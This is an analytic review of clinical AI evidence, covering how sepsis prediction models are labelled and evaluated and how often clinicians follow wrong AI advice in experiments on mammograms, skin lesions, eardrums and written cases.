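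Epic's claim about antibiotics is more plausible, and label leakage doesn't rule it out. In the Michigan data, the first sign of treatment was a lactate test in 47% of cases and antibiotics in 24%. A doctor may order a test, wait for the result and be called to another patient. An alert that comes after the doctor first suspects sepsis adds nothing to the diagnosis, but it may still lead to earlier antibiotics.

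A model without leakage could still alert clinicians too late, because its label may mark a time after treatment should have started. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 153 clinicians, who read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model that predicted Sepsis-3 onset three hours ahead would therefore prompt treatment four hours later than these clinicians wanted. But all eight patients had sepsis, so the survey does not show how many patients without it would also receive antibiotics if clinicians treated this early.

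### Health costs as a label for health needs

A model can also predict its label accurately and still fail at its purpose. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes the best-known example. US health systems used the algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as more contact with nurses. Health need is hard to measure, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

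The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Among patients with the same risk score, the Black patients were therefore sicker. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which greatly reduced the bias.

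Cost and sepsis labels both miss untreated illness, because the insurer pays nothing for it and untreated sepsis does not meet the Sepsis-3 rule. People whom the health system overlooked therefore appear to need less help than they do.

Developers often know about such problems and continue anyway. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten papers from 2023 and 2024 on decision support tools that analyse the text of health records. Where the label did not match the clinical goal, the developers had chosen it because the data were available. They then justified the work by a secondary goal and described the tool in vague terms that hid the mismatch. The sample is small and covers only one kind of tool, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

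### When an alert creates the next label

Once hospitals start using a model, its alerts can affect the records that developers use to train the next one. Suppose a patient has failing kidneys but no infection, and a sepsis alert appears. The doctor orders cultures and gives antibiotics to be safe. Those orders count as suspected infection under the Sepsis-3 rule, and the kidney failure counts as organ dysfunction. The record now makes the false alert look correct, and the next model will learn that patients like this one have sepsis.

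Such a loop could have arisen at the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. All four had used alerts from Epic's first model, and each had tuned the second version on its own past patients. If those patients were treated while the first model was running, its alerts may have affected some of the labels.

Researchers have observed parts of this process. In a large Saudi trial, patients with a visible sepsis alert were more likely to have a lactate test and receive intravenous fluids, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). An earlier study linked a sepsis alert to greater antibiotic use, which is more relevant to labeling because antibiotics are part of the Sepsis-3 rule. But no study has traced the effect of alerts on a later model's labels and shown that the model got worse as a result.

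Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for a change in the sepsis labels after the second model replaced the first, and found none. The proportion of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical rate at all four systems. This is reassuring about the switch between models, but both models produced alerts, so we can infer little from it about how many sepsis labels there would be without alerts.

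A loop can also work in the opposite direction. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, and the pressure never falls, so the record shows a false alarm. A new model trained on that record would learn that such patients are safe. In another of their examples, a model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of surviving lung failure, so doctors withhold a form of life support. The patients die, and the retrained model puts the chance of survival at zero.

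These examples are hypothetical, as is most of the work on such loops. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can stay accurate after hospitals adopt it and still harm patients, and that a loss of accuracy may be a sign that it is helping. Developers already face this problem in practice. In Scotland, family doctors could see scores from the third version of a model that predicts emergency admissions, and could act to prevent those admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes this as a difficulty for the fourth version, because a patient whom a doctor kept out of hospital looks low-risk in the new data.

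### Epic's second model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes as its label, and each hospital system trains it on local patients. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

The second model is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first model on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before a clinician ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, so the model seems to detect something besides the clinician's suspicion of sepsis.

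The Boston results are less clear on this point. Dutta and colleagues dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from orders for cultures or antibiotics, so few predictions came after the first such order, and removing them barely reduced accuracy. When they used the first lactate order as the cut-off instead, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The same cut-off made little difference at the other four health systems, so the drop may come from how Boston doctors use lactate tests or from how the researchers set the onset.

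False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's settings. The model also gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has had no blood count. In Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases for this reason.

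Some newer models use language models to read doctors' notes. Dutta and colleagues suggest that this could improve predictions by picking up information such as a suspicion of infection. Using the notes could also bring back label leakage, because the model could predict sepsis from a note that says "possible sepsis", when the doctor already suspects it and doesn't need an alert.

### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

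The best evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a tool that needed no training label. In the Saudi SCREEN trial, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues used quick SOFA, a simple rule based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The alert first ran silently on 45 hospital wards, and the researchers then made it visible to staff on the wards in random order. Among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower when staff could see the alerts.

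The researchers counted deaths among all ward patients, whether or not anyone diagnosed sepsis, so a change in diagnosis could not have produced the result. Some other outcomes were worse with the alerts. For example, there were more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, and more patients started dialysis. The trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when care was changing quickly, although the researchers adjusted for time.

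Trials in emergency departments have mostly measured how quickly patients receive antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 598 sepsis patients at one hospital, in which an early warning flag also notified a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, which matches the 40 minutes that Epic cited. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The pharmacist may have contributed as much as the flag. In a Thai trial of a machine-learning alert, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell by only four minutes.

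*Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) covers 34,087 patients and concludes that giving antibiotics within the guideline's strict time limits may not reduce short-term deaths for many people with suspected sepsis. About 40% of the patients had only possible sepsis, and very few of them developed it. An alert that speeds up treatment for everyone it flags will give antibiotics to many people who never develop sepsis.

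The most prominent machine-learning system is TREWS, from Johns Hopkins University. Its developers monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that among sepsis patients the system flagged before they received antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to the alert within three hours. But the researchers did not randomize which alerts clinicians answered, so staff may have responded faster to patients with clearer symptoms, or on days when the ward was less busy and care was better in other ways.

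The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026, and hospitals that use it may qualify for extra Medicare payments. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports the university's figure of nearly 20% fewer deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a pooled analysis of 18 studies, estimates that emergency department alerts in general are associated with a 19% lower risk of death (margin of error 9% to 29%). Milder cases may again account for part of the difference.

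Most research on these models still doesn't measure patient outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 machine-learning studies measured what happened after hospitals introduced an alert. A June 2026 announcement from the company Clairyon describes a randomised trial in which a language model checked doctors' sepsis care and gave them rapid feedback. Compliance with SEP-1 rose from 70.1% to 82.9%, but compliance measures whether doctors followed the required steps, not whether more patients survived. Neither of the large 2026 studies of Epic's second model measured its effect on deaths.

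## How often clinicians follow wrong advice

A false sepsis alert leads to unnecessary treatment only if a clinician acts on it. Hospital records are a poor guide to how often clinicians follow wrong advice, because they seldom show what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, and nobody may ever find out that it was wrong. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they know the right answer to every case and can plant mistakes in the advice. The results vary widely. In one experiment, clinicians gave up a correct answer about one time in seven when an AI contradicted it, and in another they did so more than half the time.

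### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

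| Average mammography experience | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (11 radiologists) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months (11 radiologists) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 11 years (5 radiologists) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch told RSNA, the journal's publisher, that he had not expected wrong suggestions to affect even the most experienced readers (*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023).

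The two columns of results cover different mammograms, so the gap between them does not measure deference directly. *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, in Diagnostic Imaging, notes that the study did not test how well the radiologists read without AI. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. Still, beginners did about as well as experts when the suggestion was right and far worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if the beginners relied on it more. The beginners also rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. A reader who chose the wrong category may have been only one step off on the scale, so a wrong category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

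AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study that Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of those 14 cancers without the tool and 39% with it.

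These were omission errors, since the tool gave no prompt. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second on those images with the tool than without it (0.44 and 0.47). That difference is small compared with the drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless.

When the tool wrongly marked something on a normal mammogram, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it, the opposite of what critics of automation would predict. Each mark came with a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram with marks scored 10 and 35, six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when reading without the tool, but only two did with it. If readers recalled fewer women in the second round regardless of the marks, that would also lower sensitivity and raise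 specificity, so missing marks may not account for all of the lost sensitivity.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

In Küper (2025), *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, too little deference was a bigger problem than too much. The experiment involved 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through the German professional association's mailing list. Each rated 24 photographs of skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant, then saw an AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The dermatologists knew the AI was right about 80% of the time, but not that the researchers had randomly picked five images for it to get wrong.

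In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of these (10%). In another 569 decisions, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of these (86%). Overall accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%. Copying the AI every time would have given 79% accuracy.

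The scoring may have hidden some movement towards the AI. A rating counted as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion would still have counted as wrong. On average, though, the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's position, so the scoring probably explains little of the result.

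Dermatologists who trusted the system more followed more of its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Encouraging them to trust it would therefore have helped on some images and hurt on others.

### Ear infections and an invented AI

Swedish family doctors, trainees and medical students were much more willing to change their answers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 participants, for 30 seconds per photograph. The participants had to decide whether the ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection, which a doctor might treat with antibiotics. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities for the diagnoses that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, and for three photographs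 the diagnosis with the highest probability was wrong.

Participants' accuracy rose from 64% to 75% overall, but fell from 41% to 25% on the three photographs where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Participants accepted the AI's correct advice in 784 of the 1,530 cases where they had first been wrong (51%). When they had first been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 148 of 322 cases (46%).

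The AI may not have caused all of those changes. Participants abandoned a right answer in 284 of the 3,132 cases (9%) where the AI agreed with it. They had no obvious reason to change, so some people evidently answered differently when they saw the same photograph again. At that rate, about 29 of the 174 right answers that participants gave up after wrong advice would have changed anyway. The true number is probably higher, because the three photographs were unusually difficult and people are less consistent when they are unsure. Küper's dermatologists could still see their earlier answer when they adjusted it, and they abandoned a right answer that the AI agreed with in only 6 of 2,853 cases.

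### Nurses who accepted half of the wrong recommendations

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel each read 21 invented cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and chose whether to accept or reject the recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted wrong recommendations 374 times out of 748 (50%) and rejected correct ones 112 times out of 680 (16%). The 16% includes cases where participants ran out of time, which the researchers counted as rejections. Without those cases, it would be 13%.

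The participants could tell good recommendations from bad ones to some extent, since they accepted 84% of the correct ones. They made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with the 48% they would have got right by accepting every recommendation. Even before they learned which recommendations were wrong, they reported trusting those less, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. Some may have felt uneasy about a recommendation and accepted it anyway, but the averages do not show whether the people who reported less trust were the same ones who accepted the wrong advice.

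A high rate of acceptance is surprising in this experiment because participants had plenty of warning that the AI could be wrong. After every case, they learned whether it had been right and gained or lost points for their choice. The first four recommendations were correct and the next two were wrong, so everyone had seen the AI fail by the sixth case.

The study is better evidence about whether people notice a bad recommendation than about whether they abandon their own judgement. Participants did not record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so many may not have had one, and the 50% figure does not mean that half of them gave up a correct diagnosis. Most were nurses, who don't usually make such diagnoses alone, and the researchers did not check participants' professional credentials.

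### Physicians trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. They chose 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. This training should have prepared the physicians unusually well to catch an AI's mistakes.

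Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. They did not have to read or follow the recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 20. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the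 flawed-advice group.

These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. Physicians who never opened the recommendations would have reduced the average loss, so the effect on those who did read them may have been even larger.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that trained physicians are still vulnerable to automation bias. All the participants had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. An untrained group might have done worse. Qazi's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests another way to make physicians more careful.

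However, the term "automation bias" may overstate the role of automation, because wrong information can make diagnosis worse whatever its source. A physician may also go wrong after reading a colleague's mistaken note. If such notes would mislead physicians as often as a tool's wrong advice does, automation does not help explain the errors.

The trial cannot answer this objection because both of its groups received AI advice, according to its registration document (*Trust or Verify?*). Adding a third group that received the same wrong recommendations, labelled as a colleague's opinion or a textbook passage, would distinguish the two explanations. If this group's scores fell as far as those of the group given the wrong advice by AI, the source of the advice would not matter. If they fell less, physicians would seem to be giving extra weight to advice from AI.

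A group without any advice would show how much harm the wrong advice did. If such a group had scored 80%, wrong advice would have lowered physicians' scores by about 7 points and right advice would have raised them by about 5. If it had scored 73%, wrong advice would have done no harm on average, and the whole difference would have come from right advice helping. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats evidence from single trials, or from trials without the necessary comparison group, as a reason for further research, not as proof.

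An earlier experiment came close to testing whether the source of advice matters. In 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy under either label. Choudhury and colleagues point out that substantial groups of both radiologists and less specialised physicians repeatedly followed wrong advice.

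Gaube's result supports the objection, at least for short written advice on X-rays, but an AI could still be more dangerous than a mistaken colleague. A physician may ask a colleague about one difficult case a week and a language model about ten cases a day. If their wrong answers are equally persuasive, the model will do more harm unless it is wrong much less often. The same model may also give many physicians the same wrong answer, while a colleague's error usually affects fewer patients.

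### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many medical AI products now cite their sources so that doctors can check them. Chanda and colleagues built such a system, CORA, for their experiment with 46 physicians. CORA searches a collection of dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gives the most relevant passages to a language model, which answers the question and lists the passages it used. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total.

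For every question, the physician first chose an answer alone. The physician then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, and could then keep or change the first choice. The physician never learned whether CORA was right.

Before seeing CORA's answer, the physicians were right 521 times and wrong 215 times. After seeing it, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 71% to 83%. These counts alone aren't enough to calculate the two reliance measures, because they don't include what CORA advised.

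CORA was right in 171 of the 215 decisions that physicians first got wrong, and they switched to its answer in 110. It was wrong in 48 of the 521 decisions that they first got right, and they kept their answer in 31. Physicians therefore accepted correct advice and resisted wrong advice at about the same rate, just under 65%. They changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after wrong advice. In the other six, they must have given up a right answer that CORA agreed with.

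The results look very different when they are divided by what the physicians thought of the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Acceptance of correct advice | Resistance to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

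Physicians almost always rejected a wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it. When one did, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the margins of error for how often physicians rejected the wrong answer do not overlap (17% to 53% with such a citation, 79% to 100% without). Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look well supported even when it lacks the fact that would prove it.

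It's less clear that the citations caused the change. The researchers did not vary them at random, and physicians judged them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have seen support in a passage that a more sceptical colleague would have dismissed. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others and easier to match with a passage. Chanda and colleagues assume that no passage could truly support a wrong answer, but this depends on the exam answer keys, which can be mistaken or out of date. Randomly attaching good, irrelevant or no citations to the same answers would separate these possibilities.

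Switching to CORA's answer because a citation seemed to support it was also usually reasonable, even though it led to the wrong answer in 15 cases. When a citation seemed to support CORA and either CORA or the physician was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions (84%).

The physicians arguably made a larger mistake when no citation seemed to support CORA. It was still right in 50 of those 75 disagreements (67%), but they accepted only 17 of its correct answers and missed the other 33 corrections. Their caution did let them keep 23 right answers. Following CORA every time would have been 87.5% accurate across all 736 decisions, about five points higher than the physicians achieved with its help. They could not have known this during the experiment, and a policy that works on exam questions might fail on patients whose details the question leaves out.

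The experiment used Llama-4 Scout, which is weaker than the leading models but can run on hospitals' own computers. CORA correctly answered 93% of a larger set of the same kind of questions when it used GPT-5, a stronger model from 2025. Physicians using the stronger version would see fewer wrong answers, but might find them harder to recognise.

### Why the estimates differ

Only three of these experiments recorded the clinician's own answer in a way that allows both reliance measures to be calculated. The last row of the table shows the share of all decisions in which wrong advice led a clinician to abandon a right answer.

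| | Küper, skin lesions | Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of advice that was wrong | 21% | 14% | 12.5% |
| Acceptance of correct advice | 10% | 51% | 64% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 86% | 46% | 65% |
| Right answers lost after wrong advice, per 100 decisions | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Resistance ranged from 46% to 86%, but in all three experiments clinicians lost between about 1.5 and 3 right answers per 100 decisions, because wrong advice was fairly uncommon and clinicians were often already wrong when they received it. Low resistance can therefore be a serious weakness that affects relatively few cases.

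The rate of planted errors is one reason to be careful in applying these results to a clinic. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in 30% of suggestions after the first ten, and Choudhury and colleagues in 52% of theirs. A hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong as often as the nurses' AI. Researchers plant this many errors to get enough cases of wrong advice without a very large sample.

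Clinicians may be less alert when errors are rare, so the experiments could overstate how careful they would be with a very reliable tool. But a tool that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to mislead them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool is wrong in 120 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians would have been right without it in 72 of those, but they abandon 35% of their right answers, so 25 patients lose a correct diagnosis. A better tool is wrong in only 30 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians would have been right without it in 18 of those. Even if they check this tool so little that they abandon 60% of their right answers, only 11 patients lose a correct diagnosis. In this example, the more accurate tool is safer even though clinicians are worse at catching its mistakes.

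How often clinicians follow wrong advice also depends on which cases it concerns. In the eardrum experiment, participants had been right on only 41% of the photographs that later carried wrong suggestions, compared with 67% of the others. Doctors who are unsure of an answer have less reason to defend it. Küper's team picked the images for wrong advice at random, so many of the AI's mistakes probably fell on lesions that a dermatologist found easy. Real tools tend to fail on hard cases, as MIRA and the Copenhagen program for emergency calls did, and clinicians may be more likely to accept those mistakes than random ones.

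Whether clinicians can check the advice also matters. The readers in the Nottingham study could search the whole mammogram for a cancer that the tool had missed. A Swedish doctor looking at an eardrum for 30 seconds could not test whether it moved, which is often how doctors detect fluid behind it. CORA's users could read the cited passages, which helped them reject wrong answers when the passages were plainly irrelevant. But when a check that usually works fails, it can lead a doctor to give up a correct answer.

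Several studies found that experience protects clinicians from wrong advice, though not always for the same reason. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked some aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that were not there. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually careful or trusting reader could have changed the result.

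There is even less evidence on autism. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians reviewed children's records, half of them with an AI that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, trainees were never right and fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. Judging by the study's percentages, trainees made only four of these decisions and fully trained clinicians made six.

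Experienced clinicians may resist bad advice because they recognise it or because they are reluctant to take any advice. In Küper's study, the more experienced dermatologists resisted more of the wrong advice but also accepted less of the correct advice, which suggests general reluctance. The most experienced Swedish doctors seem to have been better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, since they made more use of the correct suggestions than the students did. But their accuracy on the three photographs fell from 56% to 36%, about as large a drop as the students had, so Hedman and colleagues go too far in concluding that wrong suggestions did not mislead this group.

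Whether clinicians form an opinion before seeing the advice may matter as much as experience. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents read mammograms alone, then reconsidered them with output from an AI system, and changed the category in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Dratsch's beginners, who saw a suggestion with every image, seem to have been much easier to sway. The comparison is rough because the 2,230 readings include those where the AI agreed with the resident.

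Simulated tools let researchers decide exactly when the advice is wrong. But showing a doctor an invented probability beside a picture of an eardrum doesn't reveal how she would respond to a product she had used for a year and knew to be unreliable on certain patients. Participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, which could make them careless. Or they could be more critical than they would be at the end of a long shift, because they have fewer interruptions and may suspect that the researchers are testing them.

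Most of the experiments also require a simple choice between keeping an answer and changing it. In *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when an AI is useful to clinicians. Sivaraman's earlier research, cited by Choudhury and colleagues, found that intensive care clinicians often accepted part of a treatment recommendation, rejected another part or waited before acting. For example, a doctor who doubts a sepsis alert can order a blood test and return in an hour. The test might reveal the tool's mistake before anyone gives the patient an antibiotic, but an experiment that records only "accept" or "reject" would have to count the doctor's response as one or the other.

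## Whether assisted clinicians do better, at first and over time

Experiments with planted errors measure how often wrong advice misleads clinicians, but a hospital choosing a tool also needs to know how often right advice corrects them. In the three experiments that measured both, clinicians gained more from right advice than they lost to wrong advice, and accuracy rose by one to 12 percentage points. But in two of those experiments, the researchers decided when the tool would be wrong. Trials of language models that make their own mistakes give a better idea of the net effect.

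### Language models and written cases

Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues published one of the first such trials in 2024. Physicians diagnosed written cases, and some of them could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as well as their usual references. Access to the model did not significantly improve their scores, although the model alone scored much higher than they did. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, report median scores of 74% for physicians with the usual references and 92% for the model. Goh's team thought the physicians might not have known how to prompt the model well. Nearly a third had never used generative AI before.

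Everett's team, which included Goh, then gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a physician. The physician and the AI each analysed each case. The AI then compared the two analyses, listing where they agreed and disagreed and criticising each proposed diagnosis. The physician could discuss the comparison before giving a final answer. Seventy US physicians had an hour to complete up to six of the cases from the earlier trial. The researchers randomly assigned 27 to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to answer alone before seeing it.

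Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second, compared with 75% with the usual references. The AI alone averaged 87%, but its lead over the assisted physicians could be due to chance. The scores cover more than whether the diagnosis was correct. Graders used a 19-point scale that also gave credit for other plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

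Scores from the group that answered before seeing the AI's analysis show directly how often it helped or harmed. Four of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis and next steps. On those four points, physicians' scores rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12. The rises totaled 102 points and the falls 13, so the help outweighed the harm in these cases.

The 75% figure is a less reliable baseline than it looks, because the trial had no separate group without AI. It comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's analysis. These physicians got a second look at each case as well as advice, and some might have improved their answers even without the advice, just by reconsidering.

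Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 result to the design of the collaboration, since the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But the physicians also differed, with only 8% using generative AI for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Randomly assigning physicians to the plain model or the customised one would show how much the design contributed.

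### Advice that physicians left out

Choosing what to do for a patient is often harder than naming the disease. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built a test of such choices from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or stopping a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient.

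The researchers tested 20 recent language models and four AI products for clinicians. Depending on the system, a doctor who followed its advice exactly would have risked severe harm to the patient in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Most of the severe errors were failures to recommend a necessary action. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the systems.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two with ordinary references, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, including AI. Their plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, but the assisted physicians scored below many AI systems working alone.

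The chat records suggest why. Physicians who used the supplied GPT-5.4 on a case sent it an average of 1.8 messages, and it often recommended appropriate actions that they left out of their plans. Physicians also thought of appropriate actions that the AI had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of the AI's recommendations to the physicians' own would have produced better plans than either the physicians' plans or the AI's answers in those chats.

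Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which rewards complete plans. Suppose that a case calls for ten actions of equal importance. A physician lists five, all of them right, so her precision (the share of her actions that are appropriate) is 100% and her recall (the share of appropriate actions that she includes) is 50%. An AI lists twelve actions, nine of them right, for a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%. The study's main measure, the F1 score, is

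2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives the physician 67% and the AI 82%. The real version also gives more weight to actions with more serious consequences. An automated grader marked an action as missing unless the plan stated it, so a physician who would arrange a routine follow-up without writing it down lost points. Some physicians may also have left out a recommendation because they disagreed with it.

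### Why a pair can do worse than its better member

The results of these trials are consistent with two reviews. A meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the pairings beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of language models and likewise found that clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone, and that they did not clearly save time.

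The 2024 meta-analysis that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, covers 106 experiments on many kinds of task besides medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives its results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better.

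Arithmetic alone can produce this pattern, even if people treat advice the same way throughout. A pair outperforms its better member only if it corrects that member's mistakes more often than it spoils that member's right answers. The table returns to the clinician who is right 80% of the time, whose errors are independent of the tool's and who, like CORA's users, keeps about 65% of her right answers when the tool contradicts them. It gives the share of the tool's correct advice that she must accept, when she is wrong, for the pair to do better than either alone.

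| Tool's accuracy | Patients per 1,000 for whom only the tool is right | Patients per 1,000 for whom only the clinician is right | Acceptance needed to beat the clinician | Acceptance needed to beat the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 140 | 240 | 60% | Any |
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 35% | 35% |
| 90% | 180 | 80 | 16% | 71% |
| 95% | 190 | 40 | 7% | 86% |
| 99% | 198 | 8 | 1% | 97% |

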